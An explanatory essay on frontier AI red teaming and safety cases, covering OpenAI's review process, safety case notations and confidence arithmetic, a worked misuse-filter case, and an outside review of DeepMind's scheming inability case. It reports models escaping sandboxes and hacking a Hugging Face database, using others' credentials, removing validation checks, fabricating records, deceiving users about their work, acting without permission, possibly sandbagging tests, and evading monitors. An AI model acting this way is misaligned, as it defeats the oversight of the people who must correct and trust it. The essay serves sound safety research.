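# Internal red teaming and safety case review as constraints on AI developers' deployment decisions

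## How an AI model reaches release and who reviews it

AI developers use internal red teaming and safety case review to check a model before they put it to use. A red team is a group of people or AI systems that attacks a model, or the safeguards around it, to find failures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies apply both mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

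Internal red teaming and safety case review both inform the deployment decision. A developer may deploy a model internally, for its own staff to use in practical work, or release it to people outside the company, and may attach conditions to either. The reviewers usually work for the company that wants to deploy the model, so their influence depends a good deal on when they see it and what managers must do with their findings.

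### From training to release

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month, can serve as an example.

A model of this kind begins in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a model can reach. At this stage developers know least about the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as they intend, so OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Virtual machines separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and network barriers isolate the whole cluster. OpenAI rebuilt these defences after July 2026, when its models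 escaped a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models now continuously attack the containment, trying to reach the internet or contact agents that should be off limits to them.

Containment is looser during internal deployment. At this stage, OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model Sol under controls similar to those for outside customers.

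Release to a company's own staff is easy to overlook because nobody outside the company sees it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives several reasons to treat this step as a deployment. Staff may work with versions that lack the public model's guardrails. A model that writes much of a developer's code could also tamper with the experiments used to develop its successors, and researchers would struggle to notice. Withdrawing a model at this stage also slows the developer's own work. OpenAI withdrew one unreleased model from its staff after the model posted benchmark results publicly against instructions, and an employee remarked that the withdrawal came "at expense to internal acceleration".

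OpenAI approved GPT-6.2 Astra for release, with conditions, after assessing that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement (roughly, the ability to speed up AI research). Astra was the first model it had released that met the self-improvement threshold. The company expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and planned to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. Its tests had also shown that users could talk Astra out of refusals more easily than they could its predecessor. OpenAI adjusted the refusals in response, but thezvi thought this fixed only part of the problem.

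### Evaluation, red team, safety case and safety framework

People often confuse evaluations, red teaming, safety cases and safety frameworks. One risk they all address is that a model helps someone break into computer networks. In an evaluation, testers give the model a fixed set of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. A red team looks for ways to make the model help an attacker despite its safeguards. A safety case is the argument, based on those results and other evidence, that the company can deploy the model without unacceptable risk. A safety framework is a set of rules, published beforehand, that require the company to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability.

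OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evaluations as fixed tasks or environments with defined criteria for judging the model's responses. In one self-improvement test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to identify what went wrong in failed OpenAI experiments, using their code and logs. In another, it had to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy. Staff can repeat these tests on each new model and compare the scores. It is harder to establish whether a score carries over to real use, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had. A test can therefore make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI was somewhat surprised to find that models which often change their behaviour when they suspect a test respected warnings more often in production than in comparable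 evaluations.

Red-teamers vary the task as they test, changing an attack that fails and trying again. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early official guide, contrasts the quantitative, repeatable measurements of an evaluation with red teaming, in which testers look at a system as an adversary would. OpenAI automates part of this work with auditor agents, AI systems that use large amounts of computing power to alter a model's tasks and surroundings, watch what it does and adapt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that stood in their way, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in OpenAI's evaluations, staff confirm the finding and build a new evaluation from it.

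Finding a failure in red teaming shows that the failure can happen, but finding none is much weaker evidence that no failure exists, because the result depends on the skill, time and access of the people searching. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that the rigour of red-teaming methods varies widely.

A safety case has to cover more ground than any test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, gives an example in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It holds that a developer should be able to make four claims about a model:

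- training gave it no incentive to subvert its developers;
- strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that it has no propensity to do so;
- it never attempted subversion during internal deployment;
- its developers would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Evaluations and red teaming support only the second claim. The other claims depend on training records, logs of internal use and evidence about the monitors, so a reviewer could accept every test score and still reject the case. Reviewers challenge a case by raising defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

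Few documents yet meet that standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases into its process. Readers who see the term in a company statement should therefore check how complete the argument is.

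Safety frameworks set out what developers must do in response to test results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists the features that such policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and arrangements for accountability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have published frameworks based on the same principle, though they define and test their thresholds differently.

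The rules leave much to judgment. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, the finding that a model has crossed a threshold reflects a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This can favour caution, since OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The rules also change. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before comparing the measured risk with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier developers'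 emerging practices often fit poorly with such established methods and may even undermine them.

### The people involved

The researchers, engineers and product managers who built a model generally want to launch it. Safety staff test it and report what they find. At OpenAI, the findings go into a Capabilities Report, on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on the design and strength of the protections. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff from different parts of the company. The group assesses the remaining risk and may recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leadership to approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

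One reason not to leave the judgment to the people who know the model best is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An engineer who has spent months making a model work is likely to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. Someone who overlooked a failure while designing a safeguard may well overlook it again while testing the safeguard.

The other reason is money and competition. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases, and in a market where new models arrive within weeks of each other, a delay can lose the company customers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court had ruled on the allegation. But the incentive to release quickly exists whatever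 the court finds, and it also affects the safety staff, who answer to the same executives.

Reviewers inside the company still have advantages. They can examine a model during training, and Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers still have time to change the safety measures at that stage. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before deployment. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the risks also depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, which outsiders cannot see through an external interface.

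Much of what insiders know never reaches a formal report. Internal reviewers already have contacts among staff, while outside evaluators have to request them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would host outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, within the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of them could read the internal Slack and that few seemed free to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more staff and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

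### Four ways a review restrains a decision

A review can inform the decision-maker, force a written justification, make the reviewer's approval a condition of going ahead, or leave a record that outsiders can use. A single review may do several of these.

Warnings from internal testing are sometimes enough to stop a release. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, in an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. Because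 safety and product quality both favored dropping the release, the case is weak evidence of how executives respond to a warning about a model that customers would like.

OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, together with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Writing the reasoning down turns an executive's vague confidence into specific statements that a colleague can check. If one of the listed conditions later occurs, the company has its own stated reason to reopen the decision. Under OpenAI's September guidelines for training, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must also write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. These guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn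 from rewards, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not extend to internal or external deployment. A writing requirement alone also does not prevent a team from composing the argument after managers have decided.

Approval is the strongest restraint because the decision cannot proceed without it. Company statements can obscure the difference between a required review and a required approval. OpenAI requires a safety review before each stage, but its leaders may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so the group's review is advisory. The September guidelines set a stricter rule for training runs, under which any one of the senior leaders who examine the safety case can block the run. These leaders include the head of safety, but also research executives with a stake in the run.

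Managers who expect regulators, journalists or courts to read a record of their decision have a reason to decide in a way they can defend. A record also lets outsiders notice discrepancies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the public safety report for the launch, covers internal deployment, capabilities in each risk category and safeguards. OpenAI's own tests for the High biological threshold showed a slight decline from the previous model, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. The card included both results, so thezvi could compare them, and he suspected that the model had held back on some of the tests.

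The company still writes most of the record, and the quality is uneven. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cites an assessment in which no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Outsiders have less to read about models deployed internally. California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their own models, but Transformer notes that these reports go privately to a state office. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but this was changed after companies opposed it.

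## How a safety case is built

A safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. The modern regimes date from the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Regulators had traditionally checked whether a plant followed design rules. But a plant could follow every rule and still be dangerous in a way none of them covered, so regulators began asking operators to show that the plant itself was safe.

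Two papers apply the method to frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes the parts of a safety case: its scope, its objectives, the arguments that the system meets those objectives, and the supporting evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) categorizes the arguments a developer could make.

### Building the case step by step

The developer first describes the system and its setting. The system usually includes the model, the filters, monitors and tools around it, and the staff who review suspicious conversations, because a change to any of these can change the risk. The setting covers who can use the system, how they get access and what they use it for. Google DeepMind's safety case arguing that one of its models could not covertly pursue its own goals covered "internal deployment". Outside reviewers could not tell whether that meant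 a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). This step is especially hard for general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that a model's abilities depend on the prompts and tools people combine with it.

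The description also needs an end date or an equivalent condition. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvement in prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and for a set amount of further training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer must write a new case.

The developer next states the top-level claim, including the level of risk it considers acceptable, because "the model is safe" is too vague to check. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as their example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment. For a deployment lasting a year, that is 10,000 times as high, though both papers discuss disasters of roughly similar size. Neither group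 proposes its figure as a standard, but the gap shows that the difficulty of making a case depends heavily on a number that nobody has agreed on. Other industries often set two risk limits. Operators may not exceed the upper limit, and between the two they must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The developer then looks for hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then try to make the harm less likely or less severe, and finally ask a named person to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues apply this order to a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The developer cannot remove every relevant text from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds further guardrails. Someone with the authority then accepts the remaining risk or pays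 for more protection.

The developer then splits the top-level claim into sub-claims small enough to test. Clymer and colleagues suggest asking first what harm each part of the system could do alone, and then what harm several parts could do together. One part might be an AI agent and the monitor that checks its output. The developer supports the smallest claims with test results, red-team reports, expert judgments, or logs from earlier use, and has to explain why each item supports its claim.

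Colleagues and outside reviewers then raise doubts about the argument, called defeaters. A developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, weaken the claim, or accept the doubt and say why. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. This record is most useful when the developer dismisses a doubt, because a later reader can check whether the reason for dismissing it still holds.

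Finally, the developer states what would make the case invalid and watches for it after deployment. If the argument assumes that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, staff should measure the refusal rate in real use. The case may also need revision if someone finds a new way around the safeguards, or if the developer adds a tool or widens access.

### Notations

Safety engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the filter blocks requests for help with break-ins". Evidence is a record of something people observed, such as a red-team log. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Because the argument has its own place in the diagram, the writer has to explain why the blocked requests in the log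 are evidence that the filter will block requests nobody has tried.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses much the same tree but calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and gives each its own shape. It also has symbols for context and assumptions, so the diagram shows which goals depend on a particular setting. GSN is common in high-risk industries. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

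A neat diagram can still contain a weak argument, so *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) keeps the CAE tree but sets stricter rules for filling it in. It allows five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim with one that is easier to establish, calculating one value from others, and drawing a claim directly from evidence. As far as possible, the sub-claims should logically imply the claim above them, which often requires an extra "side claim". For example, if a developer argues that a filter works because it works for chat, file uploads and code, the side claim is that attackers have no other route. Writers who cannot support a side claim must mark the gap.

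Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

A clean result from a short red-team test is weak evidence that a filter is strong, because a weak filter could often pass too. Suppose a red team attacks a filter for a week and finds no way past it. The chance of this result might be 95% if the filter is strong and 60% if it is weak. The measure of support is the difference between these probabilities divided by their sum, which is 0.35 / 1.55, or about 0.23. With a longer search, the probabilities might be 90% and 10%, and the measure would rise to 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer words such as "low" and "high" to numbers here.

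Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters part of the case. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim, as when the red team tested an outdated version of the filter. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a working bypass. The case is complete when its writers have dealt with every doubt they could identify and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may leave minor doubts open if they have examined and accepted them.

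### The main kinds of argument for AI

Clymer and colleagues explain the kinds of safety argument by comparing an AI system to a robber who will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). In a fourth kind of argument, deference, people rely on the word of a credible AI adviser, as the diamond's owner might rely on the head of a security firm. Deference cannot be the foundation of the first safety case, because people must already have reason to trust the adviser.

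In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without restrictions. A red team lists the ways the model or its users might cause the harm, and designs safe "proxy tasks" that anyone causing it in one of those ways would need to be able to do. The developer then trains the model on these tasks and shows that it still fails. Without this training, a failure might only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or that the model held back. The developer also needs a margin of safety, because better scaffolding may appear after the test.

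In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and argues that the safeguards would prevent it. The red team assumes that some users, or the model itself, will try the best available attack, and tries to find that attack first. These safeguards include misuse filters, monitoring, and the sandboxes in which OpenAI trains its models.

A trustworthiness argument holds that the model will behave as intended even when it has the opportunity to do harm. Developers have to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use, even though users may try harder than testers did to make the model misbehave, and a rare input may set off behaviour that no test revealed. They also have to rule out that the model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought strong arguments of this kind would probably need fundamental research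 advances.

Developers can combine these kinds of argument. For example, Apollo Research's four claims about a model that might subvert its developers include a trustworthiness argument, that the model has no propensity to do so, and a control argument, that its developers would detect subversion.

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, and later ones to need other arguments. Some risks already require them. GPT-6.2 Astra is at OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI could hardly argue that the model is unable to help with a serious cyberattack. The safety case has to depend on safeguards, trust or both, and researchers have had less practice with those arguments.

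Much of the work since 2024 has produced templates and worked examples. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in August 2024 that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. In November it published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities, and its researchers later sketched a control case. The most detailed example for misuse safeguards is Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, published in May 2025 by researchers from AISI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes inability cases for misuse and, once a model has dangerous capabilities, cases that depend on safeguards.

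Safety engineers have criticized this work. Feakins and colleagues note that the cyber template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument connecting the two. Their main criticism is that AI researchers tend to write the safety case for a model that is already finished. By contrast, aircraft engines are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one of many steps. This criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework, which focuses on deployment, than to the work of Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it afterwards.

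### A worked example: a misuse filter

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that, without safeguards, could help a beginner break into a hospital's network. A misuse filter reads every request and answer and blocks those that would help with an attack. The company and the figures are invented, but the argument follows the general approach of Clymer and colleagues' misuse paper.

The top-level claim is that the assistant and its filter will add less than 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a beginner shutting down a hospital network in the six months after release on the company's website. The developer divides this claim into five sub-claims, all of which must be true.

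| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant gives substantial help only to beginners. | A trial in which experienced hackers work with and without it | The hackers had too little time to learn to use it well. |
| 2. Getting past the filter takes a beginner longer than the assistant's help would save. | Red-team hours, compared with hours saved in a trial without the filter | One bypass works for every request. |
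| 3. The red team is at least as capable and persistent as real beginners, and its requests are realistic. | Records of the team's skills, pay and time, and an expert review of the requests | The team stopped when its contract ended. |
| 4. The released filter is the one the team tested, and it stays on. | Version records and automatic checks | A product team turns it off to make answers faster. |
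| 5. Staff will close any new bypass before attackers can make much use of it. | Drills, a reward scheme for reports, and past repair times | Attackers share the bypass privately. |

A side claim connects the table to the top-level claim: if all five hold, the added risk stays below 1 in 1,000. The developer supports it with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Experts estimate how many beginners would attempt such an attack, how long they would keep trying, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given number of hours. The developer calculates the risk with and without the filtered assistant, and the difference is the risk the release adds.

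Sub-claim 2 shows how evidence and defeaters interact. In the trial without the filter, the assistant's answers to 30 requests save a beginner 80 hours. The typical red-teamer needs four hours to get each answer past the filter, or 120 hours for all 30, so the sub-claim seems to hold. Then one red-teamer spends 50 hours finding a wording that defeats the filter on any request. The remaining answers take almost no time, so an attacker who found the same wording would save 30 hours overall, which makes the sub-claim false.

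The developer trains the filter to catch that wording and runs the test again. This time the fastest red-teamer needs 70 hours and would have lost two accounts to bans. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the main team keep its accounts but receive a time penalty for each ban, while another team measures how long it takes to open a new account under the company's identity checks. If a new account takes 15 hours, the two bans bring the total to 100 hours. That exceeds the 80 hours saved, so the claim holds again, though narrowly.

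The margin disappears if someone posts a bypass online, because the next attacker can use it without having to find one. Much of the argument therefore depends on sub-claim 5. The developer keeps the red team working after release, monitors the forums where people trade bypasses, and forecasts how much the risk could rise before staff can respond. Clymer and colleagues use one month as a proxy for this response time. The developer must act before the forecast risk reaches the limit, by repairing the filter or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant.

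The case also lists the events that would end it early. The company must reconsider if it connects the assistant to hacking tools, opens it to automated bulk use, or learns that the unfiltered model now saves a beginner more than 100 hours.

### The arithmetic of confidence

Suppose the reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims and, for simplicity, certain of the side claim. If the sub-claims are independent, so that learning that one is false wouldn't change their confidence in the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The reviewers should therefore be only about 77% confident in the whole argument.

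The sub-claims are unlikely to be independent. A poor red team would undermine sub-claim 3 and probably sub-claim 2. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore give the cautious rule of adding up the doubts, which works whether or not the sub-claims are independent. If the doubt about each of the five sub-claims is 5%, the combined doubt is at most 25%, so confidence is at least 75%. Confidence cannot exceed 95%, and would be that high only if all five sub-claims failed in exactly the same circumstances.

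To be 95% confident in a whole safety case, reviewers need to be even more confident in each sub-claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of a cyber inability case. They needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall, and they doubted that anyone could be that confident in parts that involve judgments about the future. A full case has many more parts, and with 20 independent claims at 99% each, overall confidence is only about 82%.

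An argument is stronger when either of two claims would be enough to support it. Suppose the developer adds a monitor that reviews whole accounts for signs of an attack, and the reviewers are 90% sure that the filter would be enough alone and equally sure about the monitor. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the reviewers can be 99% confident. But if the filter and the monitor run on the same underlying model, a disguised attack that gets past one may get past the other. If they always fail together, confidence stays at 90%. If a shared weakness accounts for half the doubt about each, confidence is about 95%.

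Shared weaknesses make claims more likely to fail together, which helps a safety case when every claim must hold because it leaves more situations in which nothing fails. When either of two claims is enough, failing together removes the benefit of having the second. Developers who rely on several layers of safeguards are making this second kind of argument, so they have to show that the layers fail for different reasons. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns against pooling evidence about robots and other physical AI systems without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

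### Whether the numbers mean anything

A safety case can involve two probabilities. One is part of the claim, such as a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster per year. The other is the reader's confidence that the argument for that claim is right. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim to a forecast of a sunny day, and the confidence to the forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20.

Confidence in the argument can matter far more than the figure in the claim. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in a case for the 1 in 10 million figure, and think that if the argument is wrong, the true risk could be 1 in 1,000. The 5% doubt alone contributes a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the claimed figure. More tests within the same argument would barely change this risk, so the reviewers would need a better argument or an independent second one.

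Supporters of quantifying safety cases value the numbers mostly for what people learn while producing them. Barrett and colleagues found credible figures hard to obtain, but thought the effort improved the case and showed which doubts to address first. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest entering deliberately exaggerated values, such as 95% for a strong claim and 5% for a weak one, to see which change affects the result most. Numbers can also reveal disagreements, such as when two executives both call a risk "low" but one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million.

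Critics doubt that methods for calculating confidence in a safety case work at all. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and got implausible results from every one by slightly altering the original examples. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and had concerns about numerical methods. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

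Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI. They tried to make estimates more consistent by having several language models act as a panel of experts and revise their answers in rounds. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case published no numerical estimates because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

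*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets reviewers use deliberately vague terms to describe their confidence in a safety case, which a program then combines using rules the reviewers can inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats this view.

For frontier AI, the critics have the better case against using a confidence figure to decide on a release, because nobody has a record of similar systems to check it against. The arithmetic is still useful for setting limits, even for an executive who doesn't trust the figure. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of ten necessary claims, and the claims are independent, the whole argument is only about 60% likely to hold.

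## How reviewers challenge a safety case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers critiqued the case the following spring and published their doubts, along with the steps they followed to reach them, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

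### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind made an inability argument, so it did not have to prove that Gemini has good goals. To cause severe harm by scheming, it argued, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. A model with situational awareness knows what it is and how people are using it, and can act on that knowledge. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities. With H for severe harm, S for top human-level stealth and A for basic situational awareness, the argument is:

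- H requires both S and A.
- Gemini lacks S or lacks A.
- Therefore Gemini cannot cause H.

The logic is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the terms are too vague to test.

DeepMind justified the stealth requirement by arguing that companies' ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the situational awareness requirement, it cited what it called expert consensus.

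Five tests measured stealth. In one, the model had to find and use a chance to subvert its task, then remove the traces before anyone noticed. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. Gemini did poorly on both, and on a third test, a long strategic task that measured covert rule-breaking. The fourth test concerned patterns of oversight. In the fifth, models tried to sway people's decisions without being caught, and succeeded 35–56% of the time.

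Eleven more tests measured situational awareness. In nine of them, the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer and could not finish its task unless it realised it had to change a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool or finding information in logs. Models failed most of these tests.

Phuong and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their case. An AI might work too fast for people to supervise, or have another superhuman skill, such as coding, that would let it do harm without much stealth. Commercial pressure might lead a company to watch an AI less closely than it watches its staff. Few people had taken the tests for comparison, and Phuong and colleagues called some of their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They still expected the case to hold for Gemini's immediate successors over the next four months.

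### How the outside reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

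The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. They followed Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, helped create. This helps explain why some of their objections concern the form of the argument, such as evidence presented without an explanation of why it supports the claim.

The reviewers first read the case separately so that they wouldn't influence each other's opinions. They could already see that the case was incomplete, and their combined notes contained many of the problems they later worked out in detail. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have returned the case at this point and asked for the missing information. Instead they spent much of the three months reconstructing it.

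The reviewers first asked which decision the case was meant to support. They listed 14 possible purposes, from justifying a deployment to heading off regulation, but could not tell whether the case had informed the deployment decision or was only research. The public model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case and reported that an experimental version had not reached DeepMind's alert threshold, although DeepMind's safety framework, published later, called its approach to misalignment exploratory.

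The claim itself was also unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The phrase "internal deployment" did not specify what work the model would do or under what oversight. The wording was also inconsistent, since the text referred to harm through scheming while the claim in the diagram covered any severe harm from a misaligned model.

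A model working inside Google would be part of a larger system. The reviewers listed 11 components of that system, including the people who assign and approve the model's work, the software that strings its actions together, its memory, its tools, and the monitors that watch it. DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. A prompt might tell the model facts about its situation that it could not have worked out alone, and memory could add more over many sessions. Actions that look harmless individually could also add up to a harmful one that no monitor flags. The whole system might therefore be stealthier and more aware of its situation than the model alone.

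**Risk pathways.** The reviewers next looked for ways the system could cause severe harm, including ways DeepMind had not considered. A misaligned model that writes code could slightly loosen the scoring of a safety test, which a more dangerous successor would later pass. Harm could also come from a simple mistake. A researcher might test an agent in a sandbox with unrestricted internet access and powerful credentials, and the agent might use them. The reviewers found this moderately plausible. Anthropic later wrote to Congress blaming a similar mistake, a misconfiguration, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, but then walked back the letter, according to a critic's list of complaints in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

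Two reviewers checked the logic of separate branches of the argument, then criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. DeepMind had already noted ten of these, but had neither estimated the risk from them nor explained why it was acceptable.

One new defeater concerns the word "or" in the argument. DeepMind needed to show only that Gemini lacked stealth or situational awareness, but the reviewers thought that either ability alone might be enough to cause harm. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could get the information it needs from its prompt, and an aware model with no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that Gemini lacks both abilities, which is much harder because a failure in either set of tests would then defeat the case.

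The reviewers weighed the tests as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

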